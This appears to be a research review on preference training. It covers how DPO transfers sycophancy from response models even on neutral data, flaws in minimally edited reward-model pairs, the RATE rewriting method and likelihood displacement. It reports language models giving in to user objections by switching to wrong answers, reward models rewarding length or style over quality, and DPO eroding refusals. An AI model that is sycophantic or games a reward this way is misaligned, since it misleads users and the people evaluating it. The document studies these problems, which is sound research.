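A model could become sycophantic even if a developer removed every sycophantic response from its training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. They tested for sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The user then objected, for example with "Are you sure?", and the researchers measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections.

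In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B writes the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected one. The larger model is usually better, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. The table shows the results of training OLMo 3 on these pairs with DPO.

| Training | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
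| DPO on the two-model pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the two-model pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |

The pairs contain almost nothing that resembles the tested behaviour. Only 4% of the examples in the full dataset are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the labels mostly favoured correcting the user.

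Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through DPO's implicit reward. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of the first model's probability of writing a given response to the second's. Training on such data makes the policy more like the first model and less like the second in general, including in how it handles objections.

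To test this, they trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase.

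Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, but their measure of giving in to the user rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. Their rebuttals included arguments and citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used short objections. Both groups found that another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. Its developers drew responses from many models rather than from the two Qwen models used for OLMo 3. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's responses with ones from those two models, sycophancy more than doubled. The choice of response models thus seems to matter more than preference training itself.

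Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it, and about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal is evidently spread across the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to look for such signals in a whole dataset by searching for the instruction that best explains its preferences. The search recovered sycophantic instructions from subsets of ordinary data that researchers had selected to transmit sycophancy, though one instruction also included unrelated text about carbohydrates. It almost always returned generic instructions for random subsets.

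Minimal pairs can look clean and still carry spurious features. The two responses in each of Blank and colleagues' pairs are separate texts by different models, so they differ in far more than quality. If one response is an edited copy of the other, most traces of the original author cancel, but the edited words still come from the editing model. If the edited copy always wins, training could favour that model's habits along with the intended attribute. Crome places edits on both the winning and the losing side, which should weaken this effect, as should the random labels in tie pairs. Blank and colleagues trained policies on unedited responses, so it remains untested whether the same transfer occurs in reward models trained on edited pairs.

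## Checks on the edited responses for unintended changes and unnatural text

The argument for minimal pairs depends on the edit changing only one attribute. Suppose an editor has to add an error to the answer "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C" to produce the rejected half of a quality pair. The edit can go wrong in three ways.

| Fault | Edited response | Cue the reward model could learn |
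|---|---|---|
| The edit changes something else as well | Salt raises the freezing point of water. | Longer answers are better |
| The edit leaves a trace of the editor | Certainly! Salt raises the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | Answers that start with "Certainly!" are worse |
| No policy would write the result | Salt does raises the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | Clumsy answers are worse |

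Unintended changes reintroduce the spurious features that minimal pairs are meant to remove. If the answers edited to be less accurate are also usually shorter, the pairs train the reward model to prefer length as well as accuracy. If the edited copy is always the rejected one, the model can identify it from traces of the editing or from unnatural text. Unnatural text also trains the model on answers that a fluent policy will never write.

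Unintended changes and unnatural text matter more in a minimal pair than in an ordinary one, because the reward model learns only from the few differences between the two responses. One reward model learned to prefer bold text from pairs like this.

### Traces of the editor

The linear theory shows how much weight a reward model can give to a trace of editing, a feature equal to 1 in edited text and 0 in all other text. In this invented example, chosen responses in ordinary pairs score 0.3 higher on accuracy on average, and the accuracy difference has a second moment of 1, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.6. Edited pairs have the same average difference in accuracy, but the edited response is always the rejected one.

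| Share of edited pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | −1.84 |
| 50% | 0.31 | −1.91 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.00 |

Mixing in ordinary pairs protects the weight on accuracy but barely reduces the weight on the editing trace, because ordinary pairs contain no edited text. The trace's real effect could be larger, because a feature that predicts the label in every edited pair keeps gaining weight under the full logistic loss as long as training continues.

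Two designs keep a reward model from learning to favor or penalize the trace that editing leaves in a response. In the first, the edited response is preferred as often as it is rejected, so the model learns to put no weight on the trace. In the second, an editor rewrites both responses, so the trace cancels within each pair. The first design also shrinks any weight the model already puts on the trace, while the second leaves that weight unchanged.

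Research on AI-text detection suggests that reward models could often pick up such traces. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that an AI-text detector ranked pairs of human and AI writing almost perfectly, so the source alone predicted the preference. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors often flag human text as AI-generated even after very minimal polishing by a language model. The two-way detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) could not separate polished human text from AI-generated text, and the paper added a third class trained on 71,031 polished passages.

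How detectable an edit is depends on the editor. In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026), one simple measure scored 96% at detecting complete rewrites by Llama 2, but most measures were close to random on rewrites by GPT-4. When GPT-4 changed only individual words, scores ranged from 53% to 79% across measures. These detectors were not trained on the task. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs in which the edited response is rejected has a better chance of learning what the edited responses have in common.

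Language models tend to change human text more than model-written text when they rewrite it, and *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector based on this tendency. A model that edits responses is therefore likely to make more unrequested changes to human answers than to a policy's answers.

One direct check is to train a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by their surface features. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tried two classifiers on its synthetic test pairs, and neither exceeded 65% accuracy. The paper treats this result, and the finding that reward models' preferences survived paraphrasing, as evidence against stylistic shortcuts. For training data, though, 65% would not be reassuring, because length predicts only about 60% of the choices in the data that *RRM* analyses, and reward models still learn to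 use it.

Rewording a response can change the score it gets from some released reward models. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), rephrasing machine-written questions to sound more human sharply raised their scores from a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, although the meaning stayed the same. The rephrased questions scored higher than questions written by experts.

### RATE: comparing two rewrites

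Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use rewriting to measure what a reward model rewards. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute doesn't isolate the attribute, because the two groups differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a rewritten copy removes most of those differences but adds the editing model's habits, such as correcting spelling. RATE makes these habits cancel by rewriting twice:

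1. Take a response and note whether it has the attribute, for example a positive tone.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it into the opposite state and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the result back into the original state.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

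Let R be the reward for a given prompt, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. The difference for one response is then

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The calculation does not use the original response's score. Averaging separately over responses that originally had the attribute and those that did not gives two effects, which can differ. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may change the reward more than making an unhelpful one helpful.

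Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the errors without being asked to, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it back to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The estimate from a single rewrite is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages both became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

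The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose the editor's habits raise the score by h₁ when the original has the attribute and by h₀ when it does not. A single rewrite then measures the true effect minus h₁ in the first case and the true effect plus h₀ in the second. With equal numbers of both, the average is

true effect + (h₀ − h₁) / 2.

Single rewrites are therefore accurate on average only if the editor improves both groups equally. In the vowel experiment, only one group had errors to correct.

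Single rewrites do not always produce errors this large. In a second test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. They varied how often long reviews were positive. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. In a third test, on the effect of helpfulness, both methods gave far more stable estimates than the comparison of averages, and RATE's were the most stable.

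The correction can be large for ordinary answers. The paper lists the scores that ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave to eight randomly chosen answers from an online question forum and to their rewrites. The estimated average effect of greater length was +0.019 with single rewrites and +0.002 with double rewrites, while most of the answers scored between 0.08 and 0.14. Eight answers are too few to estimate the true effect, but in this sample most of the apparent reward for length came from GPT-4o's other improvements.

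Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. This is too strong as a general claim, because the WebGPT policies that Singhal and colleagues studied gained almost all of their extra reward by writing longer answers. But Reber and colleagues' results do show that a correlation between score and length overstates how much a reward model responds to length itself. The results also matter for methods that retrain reward models on altered data. For a reward model designed to correct several biases, RATE found a smaller improvement in length bias than the plain comparison did, and suggested that the model might have started to penalise complexity.

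### Where double rewriting can fail

RATE needs two main assumptions. The editor's unrequested changes must come from the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If the reward is also bounded and the responses are an independent sample, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

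Newer evidence casts doubt on the assumption about direction. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated the quality of direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge found a smaller gap in the same direction. Locating the relevant evidence in the text before rewriting narrowed the gap to 9.60 against 9.32. The ratings don't show which unrequested changes caused the gap, but they suggest that removing an attribute causes more errors than adding one.

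The editor's unintended changes could also accumulate. If each rewrite adds polish, the second will be more polished than the first, and the attribute's measured effect will include that difference. A third rewrite would test for this, because it should have the same attribute value as the first and, if changes don't accumulate, the same average score.

RATE works for measurement even if individual pairs are flawed, because the errors cancel over many pairs. Training can also tolerate random flaws, but flaws that regularly appear on one side do not cancel. If the unrequested differences favour neither the chosen nor the rejected side, they give the reward model no new cue, like the differences in a randomly labelled tie.

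Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their test pairs but rewrote only the rejected response in their training pairs. Their reward models could therefore have learned to penalise GPT-4o's style of rewriting. The paired test could not have detected this, since both responses in each test pair were rewrites. The stable RewardBench scores are some reassurance, but RewardBench does not test for this cue directly.

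### Editors who guess the context

An editor also has to guess how a text came about. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Its prediction should depend on the information in the review, not on whether the reviewer liked the product.

In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. An editor sees a positive review and has to write what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. The most likely author is a straightforward reviewer who liked the product, so the editor writes a negative version.

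With equal numbers of likes and dislikes, that guess is right 90% of the time. But an editor who always guesses this way never produces the neutral version that a sarcastic reviewer would have written. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it can still use a neutral tone as a cue. Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely context never impose a stricter requirement than edits that consider every context, and sometimes impose a weaker one. They propose sampling contexts according to their probability or suggesting several to human editors.

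The argument rests on a proof and a constructed example, but it applies readily to reward models. An editor who has to pad an answer may nearly always add an introductory phrase, while a policy may also repeat itself or add too many caveats. Ties made from introductory phrases would not remove the reward for kinds of padding that the editor didn't think of. Joshi and He found a different problem in classifiers, which gave less weight to quality attributes that the editors had left alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not cover all the ways these features occur in natural text.

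Editing models also invent context. One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a neutral question about whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they're "always the same size" or "perfectly square". After two rewrites of its tone, these phrases became "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". In another example, the original response asked the user to explain the term "task rabbit". The editing model was only supposed to make the tone positive, but it answered the user's question instead. The two rewrites can still be compared with each other, but comparing them no longer shows anything about a response that asks for clarification.

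### Freer edits against minimal ones

If minimal edits sound unnatural, one option is to let the editor change more. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried this with film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They fine-tuned one language model on positive text and another on negative text, then had the model whose sentiment was opposite to the original sentence write a new one. The new sentence had to contain the main concepts of the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and it started with either the original's first word or its longest neutral opening.

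They compared the results with two automatic methods for minimal edits and with the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. All training sets in the table below had 8,173 examples. Similarity measures how close a text is to the original, and perplexity measures how unpredictable it is to a language model. The last three columns show accuracy in %.

| Edited reviews in the training data | Similarity | Perplexity | Contrast sets | Twitter | Amazon |
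|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.9 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| Key words removed or replaced | 0.81 | 29.1 | 86.7 | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| Key words replaced with antonyms | 0.65 | 65.6 | 89.4 | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| Freer edits, neutral opening kept | 0.46 | 12.7 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 91.9 |
| Freer edits, first word kept | 0.20 | 14.1 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 91.8 |
| Human edits | 0.70 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |

Freer edits did better than automatic minimal ones on most tests. But the human edits, which were also minimal, did best on contrast sets and Twitter and tied for first on Amazon. This suggests that the automatic minimal edits did worse because they were clumsy, not because they were small. For example, one method changed only "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" at the start of a favourable review, which produced an odd sentence that was still favourable.

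Howard and colleagues compared looser and tighter versions of their own edits, and the tighter ones gave higher accuracy on contrast sets (89.3% against 88.4%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%). Removing the required concepts lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary film reviews. The texts generated without those concepts had a perplexity of only 4.6, far below that of the human edits, so a filter that selects for low perplexity would keep predictable machine text over good human writing.

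In a manual check of 50 edits from each method, only about half of the edits that kept the neutral opening changed the sentiment, and even fewer of the automatic minimal edits did. The classifiers improved anyway, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the edits worked as intended. Howard and colleagues also warn that machine-written text with automatic labels may introduce new spurious features.

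Later work on classifiers supports both conclusions. *DISCO* and *CATfOOD* obtained good results with more varied edits, while Sen and colleagues found that human edits still worked better than ChatGPT's. Preference data for reward models should favour smaller edits than classifier data does. Extra differences between an original and its edited copy do a classifier little harm if they vary from one example to the next, but in a preference pair every difference directly affects the update. An edit that fails to change the quality also does more harm in a preference pair, because the label then marks one of two equally good responses as better.

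### Whether the lessons carry over to natural text

Few experiments train reward models on edited pairs and then test them on natural ones. In *BiasReducer* and the experiment by Kim and colleagues, such training raised average accuracy on natural pairs with misleading style or length, but at best to about the level of random guessing. Neither experiment shows whether unnatural edits limited the gains.

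Research on DPO offers indirect evidence about a related mismatch, between a policy's own responses and another model's. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by a different model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM-9B's own responses helped in 10 of 14 settings. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base version of Mistral learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own, but two instruction-tuned models did worse with outside responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that a small model, Phi-2, got worse after training on its own responses.

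Unfamiliar text is therefore a disadvantage, but better content can outweigh it. These results favour editing the current policy's responses over those in an old dataset, although none of the experiments involved training reward models or using minimal edits.

### Safeguards and their evidence

Automatic filters are the safeguard that takes the least work. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues discard an edited response if it keeps less than 55% of the original's tokens. The minimum is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, where the edit must also preserve every number. These filters catch large changes but can miss small ones that matter. Replacing "lowers" with "raises" in the answer about road salt keeps 15 of its 16 words and its only number, so the wrong answer would pass even the strictest filter. A filter that uses a language model to compare meanings could catch this error, but some bad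 edits would still get through, as they did in *DISCO*.

Rule-based edits, such as DynaCF's, are less likely to introduce such errors. Liu and colleagues compared a set of general rules with a full set that added special rules for mathematics and code. The average on RM-Bench was 69.0% with ordinary training, 71.5% with the general rules and 73.1% with the full set. But more than half of the difference between the two sets came from safety prompts, which use the general rules in both cases. The special rules may have helped there indirectly, or the scores may vary between training runs.

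Rules can also draw on real examples, as in the hotel task where Moya and colleagues replaced irrelevant details with those of another hotel in the dataset, so each detail stayed realistic. This works for text with separate fields, but no simple rule can remove sycophancy or vagueness from a paragraph. Those edits need a language model, and Srivastava and colleagues describe even the model-written edits in Crome as imperfect approximations.

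Human checks find faults that filters miss, and a small sample is enough to reveal a serious problem. Reber and colleagues read their rewrites, noticed that the editor sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them, and changed the instructions. A check of 50 edits exposed the high failure rate in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. Rare faults need larger samples, since finding no faults in 50 edits is still compatible with a true fault rate of about 6%. Reviewers also have to check whether anything besides the intended feature changed. The participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study said which response they preferred, which doesn't establish this.

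In classifiers, mixing ordinary data with the edited data kept the unedited features useful. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the same for structure and jargon to limit the shift towards synthetic text. RewardBench scores barely changed for these two features or for the others, which had no ordinary data mixed in, so there is no clear sign that it helped. Mixing in ordinary data also does not remove any trace the editor leaves in the edited responses.

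Rewriting both responses in a pair has the best experimental support as a way to measure a reward model's biases. The case for using it in training is still theoretical. To test it directly, researchers could build two versions of the same pairs, one with a single response rewritten and one with both, train a reward model on each version, and compare how the two models score natural text before and after a neutral rewrite.

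### When unnatural text is useful

Kim and colleagues defend going outside the natural distribution because length and content vary together within it. In their view, a long answer that says very little is useful training data because it is unusual.

The linear theory supports a weaker version of this argument. Natural data can separate length from content unless the two are perfectly correlated, but this gets harder as the correlation grows. With second moments of 1, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variation in length independent of content, and a correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10%. Estimating the weight on length equally well therefore takes nearly eight times as many pairs at 0.95 as at 0.5. Edited pairs don't need these extra pairs, and if their labels are sound, they can also correct for annotators who like length for its own sake, which more natural data cannot do.

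The defence holds when the combination of attributes is the only unusual thing about the response, as when the padding is made of ordinary sentences. It fails when the edit introduces broken grammar or the editor's stock phrases, because these are unusual for reasons unrelated to length and the reward model can learn to score them too.

It also matters whether a policy could come to write such text. Optimisation can make rare combinations common, as the WebGPT policies' longer answers suggest. Training a reward model on padded answers prepares it for that change, but training it on text that the policy will never produce does not, even if the edit changes only the intended attribute.

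*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) proves that correcting a reward model's bias, overcorrecting it and replacing it with another bias can all produce identical results on fixed test data, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. Developers therefore also need to compare the edited responses with what the policy writes as training proceeds, and to make new edits when the two no longer resemble each other.

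## Training a language model directly on nearly identical pairs

Training a policy directly on minimal pairs can make the chosen responses less likely, even when the pairs are flawless. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-likelihoods of the two responses, measured against the reference model. Suppose a policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 10%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. If training lowers the chosen response to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls because the chosen response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But the pair has lost 14 percentage points of probability, which must go to responses outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls.

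### Why shared words can make both likelihoods fall

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calculates what one DPO step does to two responses that differ in a single token. For example, the responses could be "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C" and a copy with "raises" in place of "lowers". If each word is one token, the log-likelihood of a response is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the change in each word's log-probability can be calculated separately.

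- "Salt" comes before the edit and has the same context in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes cancel.
- "Lowers" and "raises" compete in the same context, so the first gains and the second loses.
- The other 14 words are the same in both responses but follow different text. Suppose the policy gives each of them a probability of 90% after "lowers" and 70% after "raises". Words that a model predicts less confidently get a stronger push, so the downward push on the rejected copy outweighs the upward push on the chosen one. The contexts are so similar that both pushes act on much the same parameters, and the word becomes less likely in both.

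If the policy starts by giving "lowers" 90% and "raises" 5%, the equations produce these changes in log-probability, in multiples of the step size:

| Part of the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Salt" | 0 | 0 |
| "lowers" or "raises" | +0.15 | −1.85 |
| Each of the 14 later words | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Whole answer | −0.41 | −3.53 |

(The gain for "lowers" is 1 minus its own probability plus that of "raises". The published formula has these two signs reversed.)

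The gap grows by 3.12, yet the correct answer becomes less likely, because losses on the first four shared words cancel its gain at "lowers". This result depends on the policy's starting probabilities. If the policy had given "lowers" 60% and "raises" 30%, the gain would have been 0.7, enough to outweigh the loss on all 14 words. An edit to the last word would have caused no such loss. Displacement is therefore most likely when the edit comes early and the policy already gives the correct word a high probability.

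The same reasoning applies to any pair. If g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, then

change in chosen log-likelihood ∝ ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r.

The chosen response loses likelihood when the overlap g_c·g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖², and shared words tend to increase the overlap. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the same words. Its likelihood fell more when the shared ending was longer.

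### From edit distance to internal similarity

Pal and colleagues had linked the problem to small edits earlier, in *Smaug* (2024). As Yuan and colleagues recount, they saw the chosen responses lose likelihood in datasets where the edit distance within each pair was small. Their modified loss, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the gap inside the DPO loss:

λ × max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen)).

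DPOP's penalty is zero unless the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a summarisation dataset, the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall with DPO, while the likelihood of the chosen response consistently rose with DPOP.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long shared passages by training models on a single prompt with one-token responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. "No" and "Never" are much closer in meaning than "Positive" and "Negative", which would explain the apparent conflict with the GPT-2 result. A language model represents each token as a vector, and training moves the model's internal state along the difference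 between the two tokens' vectors. If the vectors are similar, their shared meaning cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

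They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores varying between groups. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the likelihood of the chosen responses more, whereas edit distance did not predict the reduction. Pal and colleagues' explanation therefore does not hold as a general rule, but the test used ordinary pairs, few of which are likely to be one-word edits. The score also depends on length. Two identical responses would score zero, while a pair with a much longer rejected response can score well above that. A version normalised for length is therefore a better guide to similarity.

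Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response.

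That remedy is awkward for minimal pairs, since a filter against similar responses would probably remove many of them.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it, as Razin and colleagues do, to the similarity of the two responses as the model measures it. Similarity within a pair may not be the only cause. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on one pair raised the chosen response's likelihood, but steps on many related pairs interfered with one another.

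Two experiments from 2026 used deliberate edits. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn text into structured records. The rejected record was a copy of the correct one with an error such as a wrong label. On the main labels in a clinical dataset, DPO changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by between −5.1 and +3.4 points across six models. DPOP's results were within 1.5 points of DPO's for every model. A training loss that protects individual tokens in the chosen record when the model is unsure of them raised F1 by 1.3 to 6.6 points. DPOP's penalty may be too coarse for this task because it applies only if the whole record becomes less likely, so gains on easy tokens can offset a drop on the label.

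Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, used edited pairs to reduce sycophancy in Chinese-language therapy for autistic children, where a model should not go along with a child's wrong or evasive reply. GPT-4.1 edited the model's own responses, repairing sycophantic ones and damaging good ones, so both the preferred and the rejected responses included edited text. After DPO, 86.8% of responses were free of sycophancy, compared with 84.1% when GPT-4.1 was not told to keep its changes small, a difference of only 5 of the 182 test cases.

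As a side effect, DPO also lengthened the average response in this experiment from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and raised repetition from 1.0% to 4.1%. Lai and colleagues then doubled the weight of the edited tokens in the rejected response and halved the weight of the shared ones. This raised the share of responses free of sycophancy to 92.3% and cut repetition to 0.3%. The likelihoods of the words shared by the two responses also drifted less from their original values, as the token-level account predicts. But the responses in a training pair were only 37% similar on average, so most pairs were far from identical.

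Other recent remedies also work on individual tokens. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients align with those of chosen responses, and scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO on 11 benchmarks. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves the most common tokens out of both responses' scores. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains only on the corrected span with the ordinary language-modelling loss, which avoids contrasting chosen and rejected responses altogether, but it leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

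### When minimal revisions work

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, report large gains from training on pairs of original and revised answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

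They compared these pairs with three other kinds and trained on each with several losses. One loss, APO-zero, is

loss = −σ(r_chosen) + σ(r_rejected),

where r is DPO's implicit reward. Unlike DPO, it pushes the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected one's down separately. The table shows the largest gain at any of 18 checkpoints, in points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

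| Pairs | Token overlap | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Llama's answer and a separate, preferred GPT-4-turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

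With DPO, revised pairs did worse than two ranked Llama answers on both versions. They did better only with APO-zero. DPO first raised the implicit rewards of both responses during training, then lowered them. Lowering the chosen response's reward is harmful when that response is better than what the policy would write. A third loss, APO-down, is designed to lower both likelihoods. With revised pairs, it left the model worse than it was before training at every checkpoint on both versions.

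The size of the advantage is less certain, because choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test itself favours lucky results. When scores are averaged over checkpoints, revised pairs with APO-zero led the best result from any other pairing by 1.3 points in June and 0.9 in August. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, pairs of ranked Llama answers gave the largest length-controlled gain, 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for revised pairs.

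The poor results in the last row suggest that using a stronger model does not by itself explain the gain. But the revised pairs are hardly minimal, with a token overlap only 4 points higher than that of two independent Llama answers. The revision is also always the preferred answer, so training could teach the model GPT-4-turbo's habits along with its corrections, much as DPO transferred sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

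### A small gap in reward is not a small edit

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to count against closely matched pairs. They drew 200 responses per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model and picked seven at set points of the score distribution. They then built a DPO training set from each combination of two points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%. The win rate was 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean.

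These responses are separate samples, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure how similar their wording was. Two answers can receive nearly the same reward even if they share almost no wording, while changing "lowers" to "raises" can make a right answer wrong. The reward gap also depends on the reward model. In RM-Bench's example of Schrödinger's cat, one wrong word lowered the score by only 0.01.

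The poor result has at least two other possible explanations. A reward model's errors and biases matter most when two responses are close in quality, so many labels may have been wrong or have reflected style. Also, when the chosen response is held fixed, a smaller gap means a better rejected response, so DPO was lowering the probability of good answers. The first problem would affect a quality pair only if the edit barely changed the quality. The study has little bearing on tie pairs, which have no intended winner.

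### Planted cues and DPO

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training pairs and compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The table shows average accuracy (%) for three Llama models, first with 10% of the pairs affected and then with 90%.

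| Pattern in the chosen responses | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: always contain a common word such as "the" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Questions about a document: always contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Questions about a document: answer always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 |

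DPO's accuracy barely depended on how common the pattern was. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that DPO may be more vulnerable to surface cues on document questions, but its accuracy on those questions was low even when few pairs had the pattern, so the low accuracy probably had another cause.

The results do not show that DPO resists spurious features either. DPO training used one pass through the data, while fine-tuning used three at about seven times the learning rate, so the DPO models may have changed less. The tests also measured accuracy, not how often a model produced the planted word or date. In Moya and colleagues' hotel task, where the test reversed the misleading correlation, DPO without tie pairs did rely on that correlation.

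### What a separate reward model avoids

A separate reward model avoids likelihood displacement while it learns from the pairs. The scores of both responses in a pair can fall together without harm, because scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1.

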